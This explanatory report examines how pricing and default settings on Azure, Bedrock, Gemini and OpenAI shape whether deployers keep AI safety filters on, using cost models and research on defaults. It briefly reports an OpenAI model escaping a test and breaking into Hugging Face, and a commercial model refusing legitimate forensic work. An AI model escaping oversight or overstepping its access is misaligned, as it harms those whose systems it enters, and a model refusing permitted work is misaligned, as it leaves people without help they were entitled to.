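# How pricing and default settings shape whether deployers keep AI safety checks enabled

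## Which safety checks can be turned off, and by whom

Many AI products run on a model that another company supplies. These products usually have safety checks, which are separate steps that inspect the model's inputs, its outputs, or the actions an AI agent (a model that can act through other software) is about to take, and that can block them. The most common is the safety filter, which classifies text or images and blocks those that score as harmful. The company that builds the product can switch off some checks itself, needs permission to switch off others, and cannot switch off a few. Some checks are on by default, meaning they run when nobody has chosen a setting, and others run only after somebody turns them on. At least one large cloud platform charges for its filters by use. Whether a check stays on therefore depends on its price and its default setting, as well as on how serious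 people think the danger is.

The provider is the company that supplies or hosts the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their own models, while cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure rent out models from several companies. The deployer is the company or developer that uses the model in a product or in its own work. The end user types the question and normally doesn't see any of the settings.

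A product can have safety filters from two companies, as when a bank uses Anthropic's Claude models through Google's cloud. According to Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Google screens the images in requests to Claude for child sexual abuse material, separately from the filters Anthropic ships with the models.

### One request, from question to answer

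A furniture retailer might run a support assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. When a customer types a complaint, the retailer's software adds its own instructions and sends the whole text to the provider. There, the text may first go through an input filter, a classifier that scores it against categories such as hate or violence. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, Azure returns an error to the deployer if a prompt scores too high. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models, instead sends the user a message that the deployer wrote in advance and discards the call to the model.

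Text that passes inspection reaches the model, which may still refuse. Developers train refusals into their models, and AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* explains that this behavior differs between model families and even between versions of one family. A trained refusal isn't a safety check in the sense used here, because no separate step inspects the text. The deployer can't turn it off but can choose another model. AWS advises customers whose legitimate work keeps running into refusals to find models whose terms permit the work, test them on real data, and count how often each one refuses.

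Safety checks can cover an agent's actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as its text. Microsoft's filters can inspect an agent's work at four points: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final answer. In June 2026 the two tool checkpoints were still previews, and the system covered only agents built in Microsoft's own agent service. Tool responses need inspecting because outsiders can plant instructions in a document or an email that the agent will read. In coding tools, the check on actions is often a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve the agent's next action. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier replaces the person's approval.

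The output filter runs last and applies the same sort of classifier to the answer. If an answer fails, Bedrock replaces it with the prepared message or masks the sensitive parts. Azure withholds the text and attaches a code that gives the reason. In October 2024, Microsoft warned that if its filtering system was down or too slow, the request would go through unfiltered, with an error note that the deployer's software could look for.

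### Checks that no deployer can remove

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, most clearly separates the checks deployers control from those they can't change. Google builds some protections into its Gemini models to guard against the worst content, including help with cyberattacks or dangerous weapons and material that exploits children. Deployers can't change these protections or turn them off for any prompt or response. Another filter they can't change blocks answers that could expose sensitive personal data, such as financial account numbers. Deployers control the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content.

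The locked layer is narrower than it may sound. Google puts content that encourages self-harm under "dangerous content", an adjustable category. Both layers cover weapons, and Google doesn't specify which weapons content falls under each.

AWS runs its own abuse detection on Bedrock, separate from the filters it sells. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it scans images for apparent child sexual abuse material, and may block the request and report it to the authorities. Most of the rest is monitoring after the fact, which comes too late to block anything and so isn't a safety check, though AWS can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or ignores its questions. AWS stores all traffic to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days so that automated systems can search it for abuse. For most OpenAI models, it stores only the traffic that a classifier has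 flagged. Some customers qualify for exemptions from this storage. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a similar arrangement for Claude models on Azure, where Anthropic's safety systems flag content for the company to review.

All of this assumes that a provider runs the model. A deployer that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines gets whatever refusals the developer trained into the model, but has no filters except those it installs itself.

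### Five arrangements

The checks above are locked on. Of the remaining checks, some are on by default, and the deployer needs the provider's approval to remove them. Others are opt-out, meaning they are on by default but the deployer can remove them freely. The rest are opt-in, meaning they are off by default. Opt-in checks are either free or metered, with a separate charge that rises with each use.

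The table places the main platforms' checks according to the providers' own documentation, in copies from December 2025 to October 2026.

| Arrangement | Check | Setting when nobody chooses | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked on | Gemini's core protections | On | Google only |
| Locked on | Bedrock's scan for child abuse images | On | AWS only |
| On, approval needed to remove | Azure OpenAI filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | On, blocking medium severity and above | Deployers that Microsoft has approved; any deployer can loosen them |
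| On, freely removable | Azure OpenAI detectors for jailbreaks and for protected text and code | On | Any deployer |
| Off but free | Gemini's adjustable filters, version 2.5 and later | Off | Any deployer decides |
| Off but free | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Runs only on request | Any deployer decides |
| Off and metered | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Off until the deployer sets one up | Any deployer decides |

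According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any Azure customer can loosen the four harm filters until they block only high-severity content, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn them off or have them label content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" could apply for approval, and in December 2025 Microsoft added that it was not possible at that time to become one. New customers could therefore loosen the filters but not stop them from blocking high-severity content. *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots* (Rehman, 2025) reports that the default filters sometimes blocked or altered customers' phone numbers handled by bots at Rehman's company. A Microsoft moderator suggested trying looser thresholds first and applying for approval if those failed.

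Azure deployers can turn off the detectors for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) and for protected text or code in the output without approval. However, some of them have to stay on in certain uses if the deployer wants to remain covered by Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment. Microsoft leaves a related shield, against instructions that outsiders hide in documents, off by default. Defaults also vary with the type of model. Microsoft sets the harm filters for image generation to block even low-severity content, a stricter level than for text. Google's agent-building tool is also opt-out. According to Google's *Guardrails*, every agent application starts with default guardrails that the customer may modify.

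OpenAI's moderation endpoint scores the text or images a deployer sends it for categories such as harassment and self-harm. It was still free in August 2026, according to OpenAI's developer guide, though OpenAI limits the rate of free use. Deployers can also request the scores along with a model's answer, but the model "still generates normally", so the deployer has to build and maintain software that holds the answer back. Gemini's filters are also "off but free", but they take less work because Google does the blocking once the deployer changes a setting. Google's documentation of the filters mentions no separate charge for them.

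Bedrock Guardrails is a set of safety checks that AWS bills by usage. They include content filters, blocks on topics the deployer chooses, and masking of personal information. None of them run until the deployer configures a guardrail and attaches it to its requests. AWS then charges for each kind of check in the guardrail, on top of the price of the model. It cut the rate for content filters to $0.15 per 1,000 text units, according to *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). AWS also sells the checks for models it doesn't host, including OpenAI's and Google's, according to *Amazon Bedrock pricing*.

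Two deployers that both report filtering "at medium" may be blocking quite different content, because strictness labels mean different things at different companies. On Azure, "medium" refers to how severe the content is, while in the Gemini API it refers to how likely the content is to be unsafe. Google warns that content more likely to be unsafe isn't always more severe. For example, "The robot punched me" might score as more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many readers would find the second more violent. Google's business cloud offers a method that uses both scores.

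### Who holds the switch inside a company

A deployer often employs thousands of people, but a single engineer may set the filters for a product. Until recently, companies had to configure guardrails separately in each AWS account. In April 2026, AWS gave central security teams a way to impose one guardrail on every account (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). When several guardrails apply to a request, AWS enforces all of them, so a product team can add to the company's minimum but can't remove anything from it. Microsoft similarly offers policies that require minimum controls across a whole subscription.

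Without such a policy, a deployer on Azure can use a different filter configuration for a single request, and that choice overrides the one set for the whole product. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its underlying model, but once somebody assigns the agent a guardrail, Microsoft applies only that one, even if it is looser. A security team that has checked the model's settings could easily miss this.

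### How Google's default went from "Block some" to "Off"

In July 2024 the Gemini API's adjustable filters defaulted to "Block some", which stopped content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe in all four categories. On Google's business cloud at the time, only some customers could remove the filters altogether. A respondent in the forum thread *Gemini 1.5 Pro API blocking prompt help* quoted Google's documentation, which required either a place on an approved list or an account with monthly invoiced billing. An error message that a developer posted in *Issue with LLM-specific metrics in Google Cloud Vertex AI Evaluation Framework* gave the same two routes. The billing route appears to have little to do with safety, since it depended on how the customer paid.

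Google turned its safety filters off by default for two new versions of Gemini 1.5, announced on 24 September 2024. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) wrote in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* that Google did this "so that developers can determine the configuration best suited for their use case". They also said the models themselves would refuse fewer requests. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, called the new default "a welcome change".

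In November 2025, Google's documentation contradicted itself about the default. It gave the default as "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some" for the others, but another passage on the same page said the filters blocked medium-probability content by default. By late October 2026, Google's *Safety settings* listed the default as "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and every later model. Under "Block none", Google still rates the content and passes the ratings to the deployer, whereas under "Off" it returns no ratings, so a deployer who keeps the default has no record of what a filter would have caught. In June 2026, Google's business cloud still restricted "Block none" to some customers but made "Off" available to everyone, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*.

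Google's stated reason also changed, from the deployer's freedom to choose in 2024 to the model's "inherent safety" by 2026, meaning that trained refusals now make the extra filters unnecessary for most uses. That may well be right, but Google offers no measurements to support it, and in its guide for app developers it concedes that Gemini models "can still generate harmful responses", especially when somebody explicitly asks for them. In both years Google told deployers, in nearly the same words, to adjust the settings only if their application consistently required it, even though the default in 2026 was the opposite of the default in 2024.

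Microsoft, by contrast, began turning on its optional detectors for jailbreaks, protected text and protected code by default. They were off by default in Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, from about 2024, but on by default by February 2025, in *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. The four harm filters stayed at medium throughout. A deployer that took each platform's newest defaults would have lost four filters at Google and gained three at Microsoft.

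## What a deployer gains and loses by running a check

A deployer that looks at these settings at all has to decide whether a filter is worth running. The filter will stop some harmful outputs. It may also cost money, keep users waiting, and stop some harmless requests (false blocks). A deployer that counts only its own gains and losses should keep the filter on when, for the average request:

r × h × s > c + t + f × v

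The left side is the loss the filter prevents. Here h is the chance that a request would produce a harmful output with the filter off, r is the share of those outputs the filter stops, and s is what one harmful output would cost the deployer, for example in refunds or legal claims. On the right side, c is the fee, t is the cost of the delay, f is the share of harmless requests the filter blocks by mistake, and v is what the deployer loses on each mistaken block.

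Trained refusals lower h, which is in effect Google's reason for leaving its filters off by default. How far that reasoning holds for a particular product depends on h and s, and most deployers probably don't know either.

### What Bedrock charges

The fee is the easiest loss to calculate. Amazon Bedrock's content filter costs $0.15 per 1,000 text units, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list defines a text unit as up to 1,000 characters. A 2,000-character question and a 1,000-character answer make three units, so filtering both costs $0.00045.

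Whether that is a lot depends on the model. English text averages roughly four characters per token (the unit of text providers bill by), so the same exchange uses about 500 input tokens and 250 output tokens. The table compares the filter's fee with the price of the exchange on six models. The US prices come from AWS, except the one for Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from Avahi's *AWS Bedrock Pricing*, citing AWS's list of 30 September 2026.

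| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Model's charge for the exchange | Filter's fee relative to that charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.50 / $33.00 | $0.01100 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 / $25.00 | $0.00875 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.00 / $15.00 | $0.00525 | 9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | $0.62 / $1.85 | $0.00077 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.22 / $1.32 | $0.00044 | 102% |
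| Gemma 3 4B | $0.04 / $0.08 | $0.00004 | about 11 times |

AWS charges the same for the filter whichever model it protects. Turning on the filter would therefore multiply the bill of a deployer that has chosen a very cheap model, perhaps to handle many simple requests.

AWS rounds up to whole text units, so a 100-character question and a 100-character answer together cost $0.0003 to filter, about two-thirds of the price of processing them with Claude Sonnet 5. Adding topic blocking and personal information detection raises the rate from $0.15 to $0.40 per 1,000 units, though simple word filters are free. In its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS charges about €0.26 per 1,000 units for the content filter alone. Deployers save a little when a guardrail blocks a question, because AWS then doesn't charge for the model.

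In June 2026, AWS began selling similar checks separately, which can cost less. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface that returns scores and leaves the blocking to the deployer's own software. Through this interface, the content filter costs $0.07 per 1,000 units. The detector for jailbreaks and similar attacks, which otherwise comes with the content filter, costs another $0.08, so a deployer that runs both on every question and answer saves nothing. A deployer saves money by running only some of the checks, for example by testing the user's question for jailbreaks but not the model's answer. The saving matters most for agents, because they may take dozens of steps to finish one request and a deployer that checks every step pays each time.

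In December 2024, AWS cut its price for content filters by 80% and for topic blocks by 85%, which implies earlier prices of $0.75 and $1.00 per 1,000 units. At the old price, filtering the exchange above would have cost 43% of Claude Sonnet 5's charge. A cut that large would have been a good test of how much the fee matters to deployers, but outsiders can't tell whether more customers turned the filters on, because AWS gave no usage figures with the announcement and doesn't appear to have published any since.

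### How much harm would justify the fee

Reliable figures for the other terms don't exist, so these inputs are illustrative. Suppose one request in 100,000 would produce a harmful output, and the filter stops 90% of those outputs but also blocks one harmless request in 1,000. Suppose also that each false block costs the deployer $0.50 in lost business and that the delay costs nothing.

Over a million requests, the deployer pays AWS $450, loses another $500 to about 1,000 false blocks, and avoids nine harmful outputs. The filter therefore saves money only if those outputs would have cost the deployer more than about $106 each. In the next table, one input changes at a time.

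| Change to the example | Loss per harmful output above which the filter pays |
|---|---|
| No change | $106 |
| The filter is free | $56 |
| The filter never blocks a harmless request | $50 |
| The filter stops only half of harmful outputs | $190 |
| AWS charges its price from before December 2024 | $306 |
| The filter blocks 1% of harmless requests | $606 |
| One request in 1,000 would produce a harmful output | $1.06 |
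| One request in a million would produce a harmful output | $1,056 |

The last two rows matter most because h is the number a deployer is least likely to know. A company that believes its users never ask for anything dangerous can justify going without the filter however low the fee is, but if a few of its users are determined abusers, the fee should hardly affect its decision.

A small deployer also gets very little feedback on h. At 10,000 requests a month, the deployer in the example would pay $4.50 a month for the filter and annoy ten customers with false blocks. Without the filter, it would see a harmful output about once every ten months. Its staff would therefore hear about the filter's drawbacks much more often than they would see evidence of the harm it prevents.

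The example leaves out the delay, which may not be negligible. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025) measured an added delay of about 0.07 seconds for Azure's filter and 0.2 seconds for Bedrock's. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing product. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, 0.2 seconds costs about $0.0011, more than twice the fee, and the $106 threshold rises to $229. A deployer bears this cost directly if its users are its own employees, but if they are customers, it bears the cost only if they notice the delay and leave, which seems unlikely at a fifth of a second. The delay may be more noticeable with checks that use a second language model as the judge, which Kuamr and colleagues put at five to ten times slower than ordinary classifiers.

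### False blocks may cost more than the fee

If a false block costs a deployer $0.50, one false block in every 1,100 requests costs as much as Bedrock's fee for those requests. If a false block costs $5, perhaps because a customer gives up on a purchase, one in every 11,000 requests costs as much as the fee.

Published error rates are hard to apply to a real product. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for safety filters, includes a set of test queries based on the EU's AI Act. Bedrock's filter wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless queries in that set, and Azure's flagged 0.2%. A 28% rate would raise the threshold in the example from $106 to more than $15,000, which no deployer would accept. But test queries about regulated uses of AI aren't a sample of what customers type, and a furniture retailer's false-block rate is likely to be far lower. A low rate on such a test may also just mean that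 the filter rarely blocks anything. Still, the gap between the two products suggests that f varies enough to matter much more than the differences in price.

We can get a better idea of v from customers' complaints. *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026) describes a telephone assistant that answers patients' questions from public-health documents. It could handle "Are vaccines safe?", but when a patient said they had heard that vaccines cause autism and asked if it was true, Azure's filter blocked the question before the model could correct the claim. A moderator for Microsoft called this a false positive and suggested rephrasing. Another respondent proposed software that would rewrite patients' questions in neutral clinical language before sending them on, which the deployer would have to build and maintain.

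Other complaints also describe the filter blocking text because of its subject without accounting for its purpose. dw-eastwind (2026) reported in *Azure OpenAI API* that the filter blocked a query about a workplace gas detection tube during development of a quotation system for industrial safety equipment. Müller reported that it blocked transcripts of therapy sessions that licensed clinicians needed for their records. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a chatbot developer found more false blocks in French than in English and described the product as unusable in ordinary conversation.

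Two Azure OpenAI customers wanted the content filter loosened or removed, rather than a discount. 9 Spl (2023), in *Regarding opting out of Azure OpenAI content filtering*, asked to opt out after the filter blocked unremarkable survey answers, and a Microsoft employee pointed to the approval form. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, had already loosened the filters as far as the settings allowed, but a prompt was still blocked even after Bell's team had removed everything that anyone might misread.

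None of these posts mentions a fee, but that is only weak evidence that fees don't matter to deployers. The posts come from a technical help forum, where people report faults and seldom argue about bills, and they concern filters that Azure turns on by default. A Bedrock customer who finds the fee too high can choose not to set up a guardrail, and then has no reason to post. The posts do show that false blocks can stop a product from working, which a charge of $0.00045 rarely does.

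In an emergency, v can be far above $0.50. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by an OpenAI model that had escaped a test in July 2026. The commercial model it normally used refused to help with the forensic work, so Hugging Face lost time switching to GLM-5.2, which has downloadable weights and fewer restrictions. The refusal came from the provider's model, not from a filter Hugging Face had chosen, but a deployer that can't remove a check may well switch to a model without it too.

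A deployer on Bedrock can at least measure f before turning on blocking. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, in which the guardrail records what it would have blocked and lets everything through.

### Harm that falls on other people

So far s has included only the deployer's own losses. Much of the damage from a harmful output can fall on other people, such as a user who follows dangerous advice or the target of a harassing message. Any of that damage the deployer doesn't pay for is an external harm.

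Suppose that in the earlier example each harmful output costs the deployer $20 and someone else $2,000. Over a million requests, the filter costs the deployer $950 and saves it $180, so the deployer turns it off, even though the filter prevents $18,180 of harm in total. The deployer's arithmetic is correct, so explaining the risk more clearly wouldn't change its decision. It would keep the filter on if it had to pay a little over 4% of the loss to others.

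Turning the deployer's rule into society's requires changing the costs as well as replacing s with the loss to everyone. When the filter blocks a patient's question about vaccines, the patient loses something as well as the clinic, so v should rise. The fee term should fall, because whatever AWS charges above its own costs is a transfer rather than a loss to society. The rule also treats the provider's safety work as fixed, while models that cover providers and deployers together let it vary.

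Economists have long made the same argument about computer security. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that companies may rationally underinvest in security because some of the harm falls on outsiders. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, gives a reason to doubt that customers will correct this, because they can't see how much a company spends on protecting them. In its model, companies underinvest even though they try to signal their spending to attract clients. The same probably holds for AI filters, since end users normally can't tell whether one is running.

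### Gordon and Loeb on how much to spend

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known model of security spending. In the model, a company's expected loss is the chance of an attack, times the chance that it succeeds, times the damage. Spending on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company should stop when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

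Suppose a company has an expected loss of $100,000 from attacks, and that spending $25,000 on security would cut the chance of a successful attack to a half of its original level, $50,000 to a third, and $75,000 to a quarter. The best choice is to spend $25,000, which reduces the expected loss by $50,000. Spending another $25,000 would reduce it by only about $17,000 more. For the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount never exceeded 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and was usually well below that. They also found that a company may do best to neglect its most vulnerable information if protecting it is very expensive.

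Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit held for every curve that met their assumptions. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it doesn't. Willemson found cases where a company can remove a threat completely for a finite sum and should spend up to half the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raised the figure to nearly 100%. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later proved the limit for a large class of curves that excludes the counterexamples.

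A second objection is that attackers react. Gordon and Loeb held the threat constant. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also weighs costs and gains, and a defender may then sensibly spend as much as the whole potential loss. This seems more realistic for AI filters, because people who write jailbreaks look for products that let them through, so h may rise when a deployer turns its filter off.

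The 37% limit describes the best amount to spend when a company can spend a little more or a little less, but a deployer can often only turn a filter on or off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the limit directly to controls on AI agents and concludes that a company that spends more than about a third of the expected harm "is over-insuring". That conclusion goes too far for a filter with a posted price. If each harmful output costs the deployer $60 and we ignore false blocks, the expected loss over a million requests is $600. A filter that costs $450 and prevents $540 of that loss leaves the deployer $90 better off, even though the fee is 75% of the expected loss. The limit is more relevant when the deployer can adjust its spending, for example by checking only some steps of an agent's work.

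Gordon and Loeb counted only the company's own loss, and they excluded catastrophes because an average is not a sensible way to measure a small chance of ruin. In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) added external harm and found that it raises the socially best spending by at most 37% of the expected external loss. External harm can have a larger effect with an on/off filter, because it can change the best choice from no filter to a filter on every request.

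### Herley on ignoring security advice

In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that individual users are right to ignore much of the security advice they get, though experts often call them lazy for choosing weak passwords and clicking through warnings. Following the advice takes effort from everybody every day, while only a small fraction of people become victims in any year. Herley calculated that if users spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, their time would be worth about 100 times as much as all the losses from that kind of fraud. The experts who write the advice don't count that time because they aren't the ones spending it.

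Herley also pointed out that practically every warning users saw about a website's security certificate was a false alarm. Filters have the same problem whenever harm is rare. In the earlier example, the filter stops nine harmful outputs and about 1,000 harmless ones per million requests, so an engineer reviewing the blocks would find roughly 110 mistakes for each harmful output stopped. (The ratio would be lower if the blocks also included harmful requests that the model would have refused anyway.) The engineer could easily conclude that the filter was useless, which would be wrong if each harmful output cost $1,000.

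One reply to Herley is that security advice can be worthwhile for some people even if it isn't on average. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson tested this in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018) by giving participants a simulated bank account, a stated risk of losing money from it, and an optional second login step. More than half made the best financial choice, and they did so more often when the risk was higher. That partly supports Herley, since people did respond to costs and risks. But many still chose badly, and participants' past behavior predicted their choices well, so we can't assume that everyone who rejects a safeguard has weighed its costs and benefits. External harm is another problem for Herley's argument, because a hijacked computer can be used against people who had no say in how its owner protected it.

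Herley's argument also depends on the safeguard taking human effort. A filter needs no one's attention until it blocks something, so the argument applies to its false blocks but hardly at all to its fee. It applies much more strongly to permission prompts. If an employee earning $20 an hour takes ten seconds to read one, that costs the employer more than five cents in wages, over 100 times what Bedrock charges to filter the exchange in the example.

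## How default settings change choices

Often nobody weighs a filter's costs against its benefits, although the deployer's rule assumes that somebody does. The product then runs on the platform's default setting. Research on pensions, organ donation and electricity suggests that people end up with an option far more often when it is the default than when they have to choose it themselves, though researchers disagree about the size and cause of the effect.

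### Four reasons a default sticks

Defaults persist partly because changing them takes work, and people put off even small jobs. An engineer who is already writing code to call a model can change a Gemini filter in a line or two, so effort alone should do little to keep that default in place. Effort should matter more for setting up a guardrail on Bedrock, and most for turning off Azure's harm filters, which requires Microsoft's approval.

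The engineer may also never learn that the setting exists. If the filter is on, the engineer can notice blocked content, or possibly a charge on the bill, and go looking for the setting, but a filter that is off produces neither sign. If defaults persist through inattention, a default of "off" should last longer than a default of "on".

People may also take a default as advice, which researchers call endorsement. An engineer who knows little about content moderation might reasonably assume that Google tested its models before choosing "Off". Endorsement should be strongest among deployers who trust the provider and lack expertise. It should be weaker when the provider earns money from the default, because a paid filter that is on by default can look like a sales tactic. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) cites an earlier study which found that defaults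 had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

Finally, people are reluctant to give up what they already have, and they tend to feel a loss more than an equal gain. Researchers call this effect endowment when people come to feel that a default belongs to them. An engineer may hesitate to remove a filter from a working product but not miss it in a product that never had one. The effect should be small on the first day of a project and larger after the filter has run for a year.

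### Pension savings

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US health care and insurance company that changed the default for its 401(k) plan, a retirement account that employees pay into from their wages. Before April 1998, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or phone the plan's record keeper. From then on, the company enrolled new hires automatically unless they declined. It put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund, and they could change the rate or the fund at any time.

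Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after, when both groups had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. In the first group, 37% had joined the plan, compared with 86% in the second. The company dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time, but that seems to have made almost no difference by itself.

The default also held back some people who would have saved more. Among participants hired after the change, 76% were saving exactly 3%, a rate that only about one in ten of the earlier participants had chosen. Madrian and Shea estimated that about 12% of all new hires were saving 3% but would otherwise have joined on their own and picked another rate. Participants' average contribution fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Average saving across everyone, including those who saved nothing, rose only from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%, much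 less than you would expect from the jump in participation.

Something similar could happen with filters. A company that builds a tutoring app for children might choose a strict setting if it had to choose, but may stay at Azure's "medium" because it is the default. A default can therefore increase the number of deployers with some protection while leaving the most careful ones with less than they would have chosen themselves.

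Madrian and Shea also compared the default with a financial incentive. In a simple comparison across companies, participation was about 10 percentage points higher where employers added 50 cents to each dollar saved than where they added nothing, but that difference disappeared after adjusting for other differences between the companies. Automatic enrollment seemed likely to raise participation across the whole workforce by about 25 points if new hires kept participating at a rate of 86%. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different workplaces, but it suggests that a default can raise participation more than a fairly generous subsidy can.

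### Organ donation

The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. In 2003 the behavioral scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to be a donor, 42% chose to become donors. When the default was to be a donor, 82% remained donors, and when there was no default, 79% chose to donate. Anyone could switch with a mouse click, so effort is unlikely to explain the gap.

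Johnson and Goldstein then looked at real organ donor registers in Europe. In the four countries where people had to sign up, 4% to 28% of the population had agreed to donate. In countries that presumed consent unless people objected, the share was at least 86%, and usually above 98%. The Netherlands, an opt-in country, had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, with no effect on the consent rate.

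The effect on actual donations was much smaller. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%, after allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities. In most countries relatives can still refuse, and a hospital needs staff and equipment to use an organ. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), concluded that presumed consent is one factor among many and stressed investment in health care infrastructure.

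We shouldn't judge a default for AI filters only by how many deployers have the filter on, because a filter still counts as "on" if it only records what it would have blocked or is set to its loosest threshold.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults, covering 73,675 people. On average, opt-out defaults increased selection of the default option by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no outcome. The results varied widely, with a clear positive effect in 46 comparisons, no detectable effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two.

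To find out why, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design involved endorsement, endowment and ease. Defaults had larger effects in studies that rated higher on endorsement or endowment, while ease made no detectable difference. Effort is the most obvious explanation for why defaults work, but the studies hardly tested it because most of them made switching easy in every condition. Real policies vary far more in how hard it is to switch. Chile, for example, went from letting people opt out of organ donation with a tick on a form to requiring a notarized statement. The ratings were also guesses about what participants were thinking. We therefore can't conclude that Microsoft's approval process is irrelevant to whether deployers keep its filters on.

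A more serious worry is that researchers and journals tend to publish successes. Much of this argument concerns nudges, a group of interventions that includes defaults, reminders and simpler letters. A 2022 review of more than 400 published nudge effects found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using methods that estimate how many disappointing results went unpublished. The average fell to 0.04. For interventions that change the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults, it was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. The researchers considered the evidence on that group inconclusive.

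Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects follow a bell curve. If that curve centers near zero, about half the effects must be negative. Only 9% of the published estimates are negative, so under this assumption researchers must have left the other negative results unpublished. But perhaps most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The published data are consistent with both explanations.

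Replication Index also calculates that, even in the critics' own models, the nudges that work have an average effect of between 0.26 and 0.44. This is only limited reassurance, because if effects vary widely around zero, the average of the positive ones has to be well above zero. We also can't use the calculation to predict which nudges will work.

DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of missing studies by collecting every trial, published or not, that two US "nudge units" had run for government agencies. In these 126 trials with over 23 million people, the average nudge raised the desired behavior by 1.4 percentage points, versus 8.7 points in comparable trials from academic journals. In the later published version, they attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

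This is strong evidence against trusting the average effect in published nudge studies, but it has little bearing on defaults. DellaVigna and Linos left out the only trial that changed a default, and they expected defaults to have larger effects than the letters and emails that made up most of their sample. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias and found no sign that it had inflated their average. If anything, their data seemed to be missing some large effects. But their checks are unreliable when results vary this much, and weaker than the ones Maier and colleagues used.

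The more convincing evidence that defaults change choices comes from cases like the pension plan, where researchers counted what a whole population did before and after the default changed. Publication bias may affect which of these cases we hear about, but it's hard to see how it could turn a trivial effect into a jump from 37% to 86%.

### Why the long-run gain can be smaller

Even when a default has a large immediate effect, the benefit can shrink later. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine US companies that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in saving, or both. They compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Judged by the methods of the early studies, the new defaults raised saving by 2.6% of income, but Choi and colleagues estimated the long-run gain at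 0.6%.

The difference arose partly because employees without automatic enrollment gradually caught up by joining the plan or saving more. Many people also left their jobs, lost employer contributions they had not yet earned the right to keep, and withdrew much of their savings.

Deployers without a default filter may also turn one on later, for example after an embarrassing output or when a large customer asks about safety. A comparison made in a product's first month would then overstate the default's long-term effect. Launching a new product is also roughly like changing jobs, because each product starts with the platform's current settings. A company that carefully configured its first chatbot may not do the same for its tenth.

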